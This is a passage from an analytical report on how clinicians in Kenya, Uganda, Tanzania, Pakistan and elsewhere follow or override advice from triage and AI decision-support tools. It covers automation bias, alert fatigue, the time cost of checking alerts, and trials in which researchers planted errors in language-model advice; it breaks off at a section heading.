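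The only observed figures on how closely staff followed the categories come from an earlier version of the platform, which used different risk scores. *Evaluation of a digital triage platform in Uganda* (Lee, Dunsmuir and colleagues, 2020) covers its use at Holy Innocents Children's Hospital, a private non-profit hospital in Mbarara. Nurses there could take an obviously ill child straight to the treatment room without using the app. For the other children, the researchers compared the platform's ranking with the order in which staff saw them. Staff followed the ranking for 78% of emergency cases and 40% of priority cases. A case counted as followed if the child was the next to be seen, with five minutes' leeway. The researchers excluded children who had nobody else waiting with them.

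This does not mean that staff overrode 60% of the priority rankings, because some may have called the next child in order of arrival without looking at the dashboard. No one judged which rankings were right, so neither *F* nor *R* can be calculated from these figures.

Malawi has a much larger record of disagreement between clinicians and a triage app. *Improving care pathways for children with severe illness* describes eight primary health centres where the app applied the World Health Organization's triage signs and clinicians recorded their own category. Between April 2017 and September 2018, 155,931 children received both ratings. The app identified 60,021 priority cases and clinicians identified 35,752, with 26,692 in common. The app identified 518 emergencies and clinicians identified 212, with 123 in common. Some of these totals include children with only one rating, so they do not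 give an exact rate of agreement.

Clinicians generally rated children as less urgent than the app did. Three-quarters of the app's priority cases had a raised temperature, and a clinician who decides that a feverish but playful child can wait may well be right. But downgrading a child also saves work in a crowded clinic, and a tired clinician would err toward doing so. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to follow up the children whom clinicians had downgraded.

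### Faster for emergencies, slower for priority cases

*Implementation of Smart Triage combined with a quality improvement program* (Ansermino, Pillay and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the current platform at two public hospitals, Mbagathi in Nairobi and Jinja in Uganda, each paired with a comparison hospital. The study measured the time from a child's arrival to the first dose of intravenous antimicrobials, mostly antibiotics.

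The abstract reports that this time fell by 98 minutes at Mbagathi, but that is the trend within the implementation period, from 171 minutes at the start to 73 at the end. Treatment had slowed by 74 minutes when the platform arrived during the December holidays, when the hospital was short of staff and staff were changing over. The median for the whole period was 123 minutes, much shorter than the comparison hospital's 261 but no improvement on Mbagathi's earlier median of 115. Waits had also shortened at both Kenyan hospitals before the platform arrived, perhaps because staff knew that timekeepers were recording them.

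The results are more consistent when the children are separated by category. The table shows median minutes to treatment before and after each hospital adopted the platform. Holy Innocents measured from the end of triage, so its times are not comparable with the others.

| Hospital | All treated children | Emergency | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mbagathi (public, Kenya) | 115 → 123 | 119 → 101 | 108 → 169 |
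| Jinja (public, Uganda) | 255 → 239 | 244 → 202 | 257 → 266 |
| Holy Innocents (non-profit, Uganda) | 51 → 44 | 50 → 9.5 | 26.5 → 47.5 |

At all three hospitals, emergency cases were treated sooner and priority cases waited longer, which is the pattern triage should produce. A clinical officer at Jinja said, "The one in red will enjoy. The one in green will not enjoy." Only the two Ugandan improvements for emergencies and the longer priority wait at Holy Innocents were statistically significant. The Holy Innocents figures also compare different groups of children, because nurses had previously chosen the categories by judgement and labelled only 32 children as emergencies, compared with 215 under the platform.

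A wrong category does more harm when staff follow the triage colours. If staff see children in order of arrival, a very sick child whom nobody has recognised still gets a turn, but under triage a sick child with a green lanyard waits while others go ahead, unless someone overrides the category. Hospitals that follow triage advice more closely therefore have a greater need for staff who can spot wrong categories.

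Staff also admitted a smaller share of children after the platform arrived, down from 9.0% to 4.8% at Mbagathi and from 23.2% to 15.2% at Jinja. Ansermino and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have relied more on the triage criteria and less on personal preference. If so, the advice influenced admissions as well as the order in which children were seen. Readmissions did not rise, and deaths within a week fell from 29 of 2,856 children to 10 of 3,428 at Mbagathi, so there is no sign that clinicians were sending sick children home. But this was a before-and-after comparison during the COVID-19 pandemic, and nobody recorded why clinicians made individual decisions.

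### Staff and supplies at the hospitals

According to the 2020 protocol, a typical outpatient department at the Kenyan study hospitals sees about 20,000 children a year, or 55 a day. One or two nurses triage and give treatment, two or three clinicians see patients and prescribe, and another nurse gives treatment and advises carers. If one nurse is absent, the number doing triage could therefore fall by half. During the study, nurses went on strike in Kenya and junior doctors in Uganda, and planned rotations moved trained staff to other departments.

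Novakowski, Kabajaasi and colleagues (2022), in *Health worker perspectives of Smart Triage, a digital triaging platform*, interviewed 15 staff at Jinja, including three clinical officers. All 15 had received training in quality improvement, so their stated views may be more favourable than those of their colleagues.

Junior staff said the app gave them the confidence to report emergencies to their seniors. One clinical officer said this confidence "wasn't there" before. An officer who wants a senior to leave a ward round and look at a child can point to a red result, which provides a form of the backing an override requires. The same officer would have a harder time arguing for a child with a green result, because the senior could cite that result as a reason not to come.

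Another clinical officer described checking the numbers behind the advice and challenging a respiratory rate, recorded by a student, that did not fit the baby. Officers at Jinja often had to repeat measurements because the hospital took in many students, who received little training. Smart Triage makes such checks fairly easy because it uses few inputs, and an officer who doubts a category can retake a temperature without having to follow an argument. That fits Sánchez's suggestion that AI helps most where its output is easy to check, although repeating measurements still takes time in a busy department.

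The app could also delay staff. A linkage facilitator, who helps patients reach the right care, complained that staff had to fill in every field even when a child was crying in pain and the oxygen sensor would not read. A child with an obvious danger sign could be classed as an emergency without a sensor reading, so the delay affected children who were seriously ill without showing it, whom the formula was supposed to find.

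In the evenings and at weekends, Jinja had no triage team. Staff usually recorded patients only on paper, or the clinician on duty did the triage alone and wrote the notes by hand. For many of the children who arrived at these times, there was no triage advice to override.

Shortages of drugs, syringes and blood came up repeatedly. When a drug ran out, staff had to send the carer to buy it, and some carers had come alone from another district and did not know the town. A paediatrician called it "very demotivating" to identify an emergency and be unable to treat it in time. An officer in that position can make a good decision but cannot act on it. In response, staff listed the drugs in stock, so that clinicians could avoid prescribing those that had run out, and set up an emergency drug cupboard.

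Shortages can also force officers to override advice regardless of its quality. *Assessing the capacity of primary healthcare facilities and healthcare workers* (Ouma, Omondi and colleagues, 2025) covers diabetes and high blood pressure care in Kisumu County, Kenya. It estimates that nearly 80% of facilities referred patients elsewhere because they lacked clinical capacity or essential medicines, though the confidence interval ran from 49% to 94%. If software recommended treating such a patient on site, the officer would still have to refer them, and the log would show a rejection of correct advice.

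Senior help is also limited. A level III health centre in Uganda has about 18 staff, including a senior clinical officer, according to *Characterizing Telehealth Barriers and Preferences to Promote Acceptable Implementation Strategies*. A senior officer who doubts the software may have nobody on site with more training to ask. The same study reports that remote consultation happens mostly at referral hospitals.

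### What five years of support involved

Keeping digital triage going for five years at Holy Innocents took extra staff and training as well as an app. *Improving pediatric care in Uganda with a digital platform* (Goertzen, Pillay and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff there were triaging 91% of outpatients by October 2023. The monthly median time to antimicrobials fell from 77.6 to 53.6 minutes. Over the same period, the hospital went from two to four nurses per shift, added two physicians, held refresher training twice a year and connected the app to its electronic records so that staff did not have to type patients' details twice. Nurses and clinical officers also attended a workshop on assessing children, after the team noticed that the app was not enough without that skill. The study cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the extra staff.

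Holy Innocents' weekly reports covered the department's triage numbers and treatment times, while Penda ranked individual officers by their unresolved alerts. The Holy Innocents reports gave clinicians no personal compliance score that would fall if they called in a child out of order.

Staff had used Smart Triage for more than 150,000 children by November 2024, according to BC Children's Hospital Research Institute's *What is Smart Triage?*, a page by the platform's developers. Mbagathi has since built the formula into its own record system. *Exploring two-way text messages for post-discharge follow-up and quality improvement* (Huxford, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes follow-up at Gulu, a public hospital in northern Uganda. Researchers there enrolled carers at triage for a call a week after discharge and added automated text messages in June 2022. If a hospital passed the replies to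 the officers who had sent the children home, those officers could learn which green results to distrust.

### ePOCT+ and the decision to withhold antibiotics

ePOCT+ is not machine learning. It follows rules that its designers wrote from clinical guidelines and evidence, so the same answers always produce the same advice. It is still informative here, because a clinician using it faces a familiar problem: a screen recommends one treatment, the clinician was planning another, and a parent is waiting. Researchers have also tested it in a large randomized trial.

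The software runs on a tablet and prompts the clinician for the child's symptoms, signs and test results. *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* describes how the software's forerunner, e-POCT, guided clinicians through the whole consultation in the same way. Every child had a malaria test, a haemoglobin test and an oxygen reading. Some also had a test for C-reactive protein, a substance in the blood that rises with inflammation and can help show whether a child needs an antibiotic.

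*A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2024) compared Tanzanian health facilities randomly assigned to ePOCT+ with facilities that continued usual care. The trial covered 44,306 sick children under 15. Children at ePOCT+ facilities were almost three times less likely to receive an antibiotic, so clinicians must have changed many prescriptions. Clinical failure did not increase. In the Nairobi trial of AI Consult, officers used antibiotics correctly about as often with the tool as without it.

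In a smaller study, a research assistant sat in on consultations at nine facilities with ePOCT+ and nine without. *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*, a systematic review, summarises what the observers found:

| | With ePOCT+ | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 14 major symptoms and signs assessed | 46% | 26% |
| Visits with an antibiotic prescription | 37.3% | 76.4% |
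| Appropriate antibiotic decisions | 81.9% | 51.4% |

About 18% of antibiotic decisions were still inappropriate at facilities with the tool. Some clinicians may have considered the advice and rejected it, which would be a poor override. Others may not have used the tablet, or may have entered wrong answers and followed the resulting advice. Staff could override the advice in practice, whatever the software allowed, because a tablet cannot stop a clinician from handing over amoxicillin. The figures do not show how often their overrides were appropriate.

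The first row matters more for overriding. Even with the tool prompting them, clinicians assessed fewer than half of the signs the researchers considered important. A clinician who has not counted a child's breaths has no observation of their own to compare with the recommendation. If they guess an answer to reach the next screen, the advice will be based on that guess.

Along with the tablet, facilities received the blood tests and oxygen meters, and clinicians received training and mentorship. A C-reactive protein result gives a clinician a reason to accept advice against an antibiotic, and something to show a parent who expects one. Where the test strips have run out, the clinician has only the software's recommendation to rely on.

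Tan and colleagues contrast their result with those of similar tools in routine health programmes in Nigeria, Afghanistan, Burkina Faso and South Africa, which reduced antibiotic use less or not at all. *Electronic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, another review, also found mixed effects. To explain the difference, Tan and colleagues point to their algorithm, which covers more conditions and uses C-reactive protein. The training and mentorship may also have helped. In either case, a health ministry that bought only the tablets would be unlikely to reproduce the Tanzanian result.

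Researchers have since taken ePOCT+ to 32 health centres in Rwanda. According to *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, half the centres used it from the start, and the other half gave standard care for five months before switching over. During those months, the second group entered patients' details in the same app without the algorithm. This design helps separate the effect of the advice from the effect of filling in a structured form, which alone could remind a clinician to examine the child more fully.

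### Kiambu: expert approval and double data entry

NCDAI resembles AI Consult more closely than the other two tools do. It uses a large language model that looks up reference material before answering, and it advises on chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. *Feasibility, acceptance, and workflow integration of an AI-enabled clinical decision support system* (Kamau, Mbugua and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it at ten health facilities in Kiambu County.

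To measure what they call clinical acceptance, the researchers collected 300 independent reviews of its recommendations by expert physicians. The experts agreed with 67.0%, partly agreed with 26.3% and disagreed with 6.7%, mostly over drugs and treatment plans. The paper combines full and partial agreement to report 93.3% agreement. For a clinician at the desk, it is more useful to know that the expert would have changed at least part of the recommendation in about a third of the reviews. Clinicians would need to find those parts and leave them out, and this kind of partial following made the Nairobi alert review so hard to interpret.

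These reviews measure experts' judgments of the advice. They do not record overrides, because the experts were not treating the patients and had no queue of others waiting. A physician asked to review a drug plan is also more likely to find fault with it than an officer who has asked the software for help.

The evidence on the clinicians themselves comes from a survey of 29 people and interviews with 11. In the survey, 86% reported moderate or good computer skills, though this does not show that they could recognise an unsuitable dose. 69% already knew about AI in healthcare. The other nine or so respondents would presumably need an explanation of how such a tool can go wrong before anyone could expect them to catch its errors.

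Interviewees' main complaint was having to enter the same information twice, once on paper and once in the software, while large numbers of patients waited. Kamau and colleagues conclude that this extra work is the main barrier to adoption, and that clinicians are not reluctant to use AI. They call for investment in digital systems that would replace the paper ones. This would also help with overriding, since clinicians who have to record a patient's history twice have less time to question the software's recommendation. But the finding is about what stops people from using the tool, so it does not show whether those who used it felt able to reject its advice.

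Double entry persisted even though integration seems to have been the original plan. Grand Challenges' *AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support* describes a grant, apparently for the same project, to connect ChatGPT and a medical language model to the county's existing health information systems. Connecting to those systems saves little typing if a facility still keeps its main records in a book.

Kiambu County has meanwhile authorised doctors, nurses and other health practitioners to use AI in treating patients, after a training session on decision support for chronic disease, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Kiambu County Embraces Use of AI in Healthcare*. TV47's *AI clinical support tool piloted for doctors in Kiambu County* reports that Thika Level 5 Hospital, also in the county, is piloting another product, MedRef AI. The tool gives clinicians references that follow health ministry guidelines,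 and training at the hospital covers how to use it alongside routine practice.

The 300 reviews could make that training more useful. In them, experts disagreed with about 20 recommendations and accepted 79 only in part. Trainers could mix these with sound recommendations and give them to Kiambu's clinicians without the experts' verdicts. The trainers could then measure both *F* and *R* in an afternoon, and the clinicians would get practice finding the errors.

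## Workload: time pressure, repeated alerts and crowded emergency departments

A clinical officer with a full waiting room can save time by accepting the software's advice unchecked or by dismissing it unread. The first habit lowers *R* (wrong advice rejected) and the second lowers *F* (right advice followed). Research on pathologists, emergency nurses and American primary care has found both habits, and workload may encourage whichever response is quicker on a given screen. Because this research covers other clinicians, it can only suggest what to expect of clinical officers.

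### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

Most writers expect busy clinicians to defer to the software. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) write in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* that high workload and limited time make automation bias more likely. They imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who may feel that overruling the software is like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone.

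Experimental results are less consistent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. In the paper's own experiment, 28 pathology staff, including 25 pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumour cells.

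The participants first judged the images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers used a working model with natural errors. It detected cells very accurately in about half of the images and made substantial errors in the rest.

An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing.

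| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error working alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct first estimate abandoned for wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The reliance score measures how far people moved from their first estimate towards the AI's. Someone who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5.

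Participants abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%. The 560 include estimates where the AI was right, so this percentage doesn't give *R*. In another 29 cases, the AI led someone from a wrong judgement to a right one. So although the AI reduced the average error, it didn't clearly improve decisions about the 25% threshold. Some of the 38 judgements might have changed anyway, because people who repeat an estimate after two weeks rarely give the same figure. No group repeated the task without the AI, so the number that would have changed is unknown.

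Time pressure did not make participants abandon correct judgements more often. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that it made the resulting errors larger, but there were only 19 cases in each condition, and a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would produce such a gap nearly one time in five. The evidence that time pressure increased reliance on the AI is stronger, though the increase was small. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the main results from the same 28 people, so the two papers count as one experiment.

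Staff who had more experience or felt more confident working alone relied on the AI less. If that holds for clinical officers, the newly licensed would be the most likely to defer to it on a busy day. However, a countdown is a poor substitute for a real queue, in which an officer can always take another minute but every other patient then waits a minute longer.

### More reminders, fewer accepted

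Older research suggests that clinicians tend to ignore alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and mid-2013. The clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and blood tests, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

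Ancker and colleagues found that for each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them. Suppose a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, or 60 in every 100 visits. At four per visit, the acceptance rate would fall to 14%, or 56 reminders, and at five to about 10%, or 49. In this example, each added reminder reduces the total number accepted. But the study compared different clinicians and did not experimentally vary the number of reminders. Clinicians with sicker patients may have received more reminders and had better reasons to postpone them.

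Acceptance also fell with repetition, by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. About a quarter of reminders were such repeats, and clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode 88% of its repeats. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not generally decline over time. The number of messages clinicians have to deal with therefore seems to matter more than how long they have been seeing them.

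The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. This is weaker evidence about workload than it appears, because Ancker and colleagues counted patients and visits per year. A part-time clinician with a low annual total may have more rushed days than a full-time colleague with a high one. The records did not cover time pressure or interruptions.

Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, perhaps because they had less training in pharmacology. Clinical officers train for less time than doctors, so they might also accept alerts more often. But the nurse practitioners accepted only 0.9% of the alerts, and nobody judged which alerts were right.

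Other research also links frequent alerts to reduced attention. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review, describes a study of British hospital nurses by Slight and colleagues. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. However, the nurses rated their own vigilance, and those with more alerts may also have had sicker patients. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, also a review, found that 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts reported mainly negative effects. Staff sometimes ignored alarms or switched them off.

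Staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another purpose. Some felt little fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

### Why busy clinicians defer to some tools and ignore others

The effort each response took could explain both patterns, though neither Rosbach nor Ancker tested this. The pathologists had to enter a number anyway, so moving towards the AI's number took no extra effort. The New York clinicians could dismiss a reminder at once, while accepting it usually meant arranging a vaccine or a test.

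A triage tool in British general practice makes it quicker to agree than to disagree. *Designing for situated AI-human decision making* (Wilson, Scott and colleagues, 2024) describes software that reads patients' online requests and suggests which team should respond, how and how soon. Staff can approve all three suggestions with one click, but must change each field separately to disagree. Wilson and colleagues found possible time savings in some practices and no evidence of a change in accuracy. However, they had no reliable record of the right decisions, so the evaluation could have missed an increase in wrong suggestions that staff approved.

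In the 2025 trial, AI Consult made it easy for officers to click past a red alert or copy the AI's suggestions into their notes. A tired officer might dismiss an alert about the need for another examination and also copy in a treatment plan without doing the examination it requires.

### Emergency nurses and the suggested triage level

Emergency nurses, like clinical officers, judge urgency under heavy time pressure. According to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, a nurse has three to five minutes to triage a patient. A two-minute check of the software's advice would take about half of that time.

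Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States in the six months before and after each department adopted an AI triage tool. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the company that owns the tool, explain in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* how it sets a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The software uses the patient's age, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems to estimate three risks. A high enough risk of death, intensive care or emergency surgery leads to level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the chance of admission to hospital determines whether the tool recommends 3, 4 or 5. The nurse sees the level and a plain-language explanation of what led to it within seconds.

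*What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article about the study, reports that nurses marked whether they agreed with the AI and then assigned their own triage level. The article does not give the overall rate of disagreement. Nurses who often agreed with the AI generally did better than the AI alone, while those who rarely agreed always did worse.

This comparison provides some evidence on whether nurses were right to depart from the AI's suggestions. When a nurse assigns the suggested level, the nurse and the AI are equally right or wrong, so any difference in their performance on the same patients must come from cases where they disagree. On balance, nurses who agreed with the AI more often seem to have improved on its advice when they departed from it, while those who agreed less often seem to have made it worse. Taylor and colleagues caution that the first group may simply have been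 better clinicians. The comparison gives managers a reason to look at which suggestions a nurse rejects before trying to change how many.

Another study gives less reason to trust departures from AI recommendations. According to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service, Nover and colleagues (2025) asked triage nurses to predict which patients the hospital would admit. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and a machine learning model 85.4%, and adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve the result. However, the study measured admission rather than urgency, and an average may not show the occasional case in which a nurse knows something decisive about a patient.

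It is less clear how crowding affects nurses' departures from the software's recommendations. Taylor and colleagues' before-and-after comparison cannot show whether nurses disagreed more often on busy shifts. Hong, Crowder and colleagues write in *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage* that how such tools fit into nurses' work and affect patients is poorly defined. Crowding does seem to make nurses' own triage less accurate, since *Interpretable Machine Learning for Emergency Department Triage* cites research in which it greatly increased misclassification. If so, nurses' reasons for departing from the software would also be less reliable when the department is full and there is least time to check them.

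The American departments saved time, but they used it to see more patients. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 minutes of this reduction to the tool. The departments handled 9.6% more visits without more staff or space, although part of that rise may reflect patients returning after the pandemic. By one costing method, the hospitals' operating margin rose by $12.6 million. Managers therefore had a strong financial reason to fill the saved time with more patients, which left nurses no extra time to question the software's advice.

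### How long it would take to check every red alert

In the mid-2025 review at Penda, physicians rated 42 of 1,000 red alerts unsafe. At that rate, a clinical officer would have to check about 24 red alerts (1,000 ÷ 42) to find an unsafe one. The figures in the table are calculated rather than observed. They assume that an officer sees 40 patients in an eight-hour shift, gets at most one red alert per visit and spends two minutes checking each alert.

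| Share of visits with a red alert | Alerts per shift | Checking time per shift | Shifts per unsafe alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 8 minutes | 6.0 |
| 20% | 8 | 16 minutes | 3.0 |
| 35% | 14 | 28 minutes | 1.7 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 minutes | 1.2 |

The 35% row is closest to Penda, where about that share of visits began with a red signal by April 2025. Forty consultations of 11 minutes, the median in the trial, take up 440 of the shift's 480 minutes. That leaves the officer 40 minutes for everything else, including meals, handovers and phone calls, and checking would use 28 of them. The 11 minutes may already include some checking, in which case it would add less time.

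Two minutes is enough to reread an entry or open a guideline. Re-examining a child might take five, and 14 such checks would take 70 minutes, which the officer does not have. The calculation also leaves out recommendations that are wrongly reassuring. To guard against those too, the officer would have to check all 40 visits, which would take 80 minutes at two minutes each.

### Why rare errors discourage checking

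Whatever the share of visits with an alert, an officer would spend about 48 minutes on checks for each unsafe alert encountered. If the checks revealed only half of the unsafe ones, each one caught would cost about 95 minutes. In general, a check is worthwhile when

*q* × *s* × *H* > *c*,

where *q* is the share of alerts that are unsafe, *s* is the chance that a check reveals the problem, *H* is the harm avoided and *c* is the cost of the check. With *q* at 4.2%, *s* at 50% and *c* at two minutes, the harm avoided must be worth more than 95 minutes of the officer's time. A severe drug reaction or a missed case of meningitis would easily exceed that, though a slightly unsuitable cough remedy might not.

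About 23 of every 24 checks find nothing wrong. If unsafe alerts arrive at random, an officer who checks 24 in a row has a 36% chance of finding none, and even after 50 the chance is 12%. Every check immediately takes up the officer's time and delays the waiting patients. When a check does catch an unsafe alert, the one patient who benefits never learns of the danger. After several days of finding nothing, an officer could reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time, even though it is worthwhile on average.

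Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may respond to alerts about as often as responding is useful, which psychologists call probability matching. An officer who checked red alerts this way would scrutinise about one in 24, and if the officer chose them at random, *R* would be only about 4%. Penda's officers rejected 40% of unsafe alerts outright, so something about the patient or the advice probably made them suspicious in at least some cases.

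Officers can therefore save time by choosing which alerts to check. For example, if a third of red alerts contained three-quarters of the unsafe ones, checking only that third would cut the time needed to find each unsafe alert from 48 minutes to about 21. Penda could use its physicians' ratings to find out whether some kinds of alert, such as those recommending a drug, are unsafe more often, so that officers would know which are most worth a two-minute check.

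### Designs that save time

Removing useless alerts has some measured effect on override rates. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that retired irrelevant warnings about drug interactions, after which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, doubling the share of alerts they accepted from 7% to 14%. The figures do not show whether the pharmacists became better at recognising wrong alerts, and some of the change may have come from removing alerts that everyone had rejected.

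Another option, which Ancker and colleagues favour, is to suppress repeated alerts. This would suit AI Consult, which in early 2025 ran each check without a record of its earlier advice. An officer who had examined a child and rejected an alert could get much the same alert after editing the next field. The software could instead store the officer's reason and alert again only if new information made the case more serious. But if the officer had dismissed the first alert without reading it, suppression would remove a second chance to catch a real problem, so the software should require a reason before silencing a severe warning.

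Many designs ask users for a reason only when they disagree with the recommendation, and giving one takes time. In *Mobile Decision Support Tool for Emergency Departments and Mass Casualty Incidents (EDIT)*, nurses must explain their decision only when they reject the suggested triage category. This produces a useful record, but it also gives busy nurses an incentive to accept the suggestion.

A one-step override would avoid most of the extra work of disagreeing with an alert. AI Consult's officers already have to acknowledge each red alert, so Penda could replace that single button with several: "will do", "already done", "examined and not present", "patient declined" and "not available here". Disagreeing would then take one tap, the same as agreeing. Some officers would tap whichever button was nearest, so a senior clinician would need to compare a sample of answers with the notes.

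The remedies proposed in the review that describes Slight's study include requiring clinicians to give a reason for rejecting a severe alert, ranking alerts by severity, and using machine learning to suppress alerts that a clinician usually rejects. The review reports that each has proved feasible at single sites, but this doesn't show that clinicians reject more wrong advice as a result. Machine learning also adds a risk, because if an exhausted officer regularly dismissed correct warnings about dehydration, the software would learn to stop showing them.

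Automatic data entry could save time without hiding any advice. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* describes a triage system, used in nine Shanghai emergency departments, that takes vital signs directly from the hospital's records. In Kiambu, ending double data entry could save more time than redesigning the alerts.

Managers would still have to protect any time these changes saved. At Penda's rate of red alerts, spending two minutes checking each one would add an average of 0.7 minutes per visit. To keep the same 40 minutes free for everything else, a clinic would have to schedule 37 or 38 patients per officer instead of 40, and either hire more officers or turn some patients away.

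## Training: trials with doctors taught to question AI

Extra time to check an alert helps only if the officer can tell good advice from bad, which depends partly on training. In Pakistan, doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI still did worse when researchers planted errors in its advice. All the doctors in the trial had taken the course, so it doesn't show whether they would have done even worse without it. In a later trial, an on-screen warning improved doctors' scores. Both trials tested doctors on written cases, so the results apply only partly to clinical officers.

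### Errors planted in half the cases

Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) ran the first of these trials from June to August 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants had medical degrees and had completed the course, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each participant had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases and could consult ready-made recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with the usual reference sources.

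The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive all six recommendations unmodified and 22 to receive three of the six with errors. The trial's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

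| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about twice as large, at 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The errors could not mislead those who didn't consult it, so the loss was probably larger still among those who did. But a doctor who spotted one error may also have stopped trusting the sound recommendations, in which case some of the loss came from the three cases with sound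 advice.

### What the comparison isolates

At Penda in Kenya, reviewers had to decide afterwards which advice was harmful, and often could not tell whether it had caused an officer's mistake. The Pakistani researchers knew which advice was wrong because they had put the errors in deliberately. They gave two groups of doctors the same cases and randomly assigned which group saw the errors. Their trial therefore gives far stronger evidence that the errors caused the difference in scores than the Penda reviews give that the advice caused officers' mistakes.

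The estimated 28-point difference is probably too large as a measure of deference, though, because the comparison group had correct advice on the same three cases. A doctor who noticed a planted error and rejected it still had to solve the case without correct advice, and could score lower for that reason alone. The estimate therefore includes both the harm of being misled and the loss of good advice.

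An earlier trial by the same group suggests that good advice helped doctors a lot. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* compared doctors who could use a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. All 60 had AI training, and 58 completed the study. The average score was 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

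The 27.5-point gain nearly equals the estimated 28-point loss, so doctors given wrong advice may have done about as well, on average, as they would have with no AI. Some could have copied the errors while others rejected them and reasoned unaided. The comparison is loose because the two trials ran separately and doctors using the model scored much lower in the earlier one.

Other research suggests that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below baseline. The Pakistani doctors were probably misled to some extent, but how much is uncertain.

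### Higher average scores can hide errors

A tool can be very useful on average and still harm the patients for whom its advice is wrong. Physicians rated 4.2% of Penda's red alerts unsafe. If the same share of a tool's recommendations were wrong, and each wrong one lowered a score by 28 points, the average score would fall by only 1.2 points, which is small next to a gain of 27.5. A manager who saw only the average would have little reason to look for the errors.

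Both groups in the Pakistani trial had taken the course, so the trial tested access to the model and does not show whether the training caused the gain. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, an earlier American trial with 50 physicians who were not required to take a similar course, access to GPT-4 made almost no difference (a median of 76% with it and 74% without). The lack of a course could explain why the results differed, but the American physicians also scored far higher without AI, which may have left them less to gain.

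The Pakistani doctors did not make full use of the model either, since it scored 11.5 points higher working alone than the doctors who had access to it. Yet LUMS reports that physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. These are often a clinical officer's best reasons for an override, so a course that only taught officers to trust the model more could lead them to follow it in some cases where their own judgment is better.

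### A traffic light for doubtful advice

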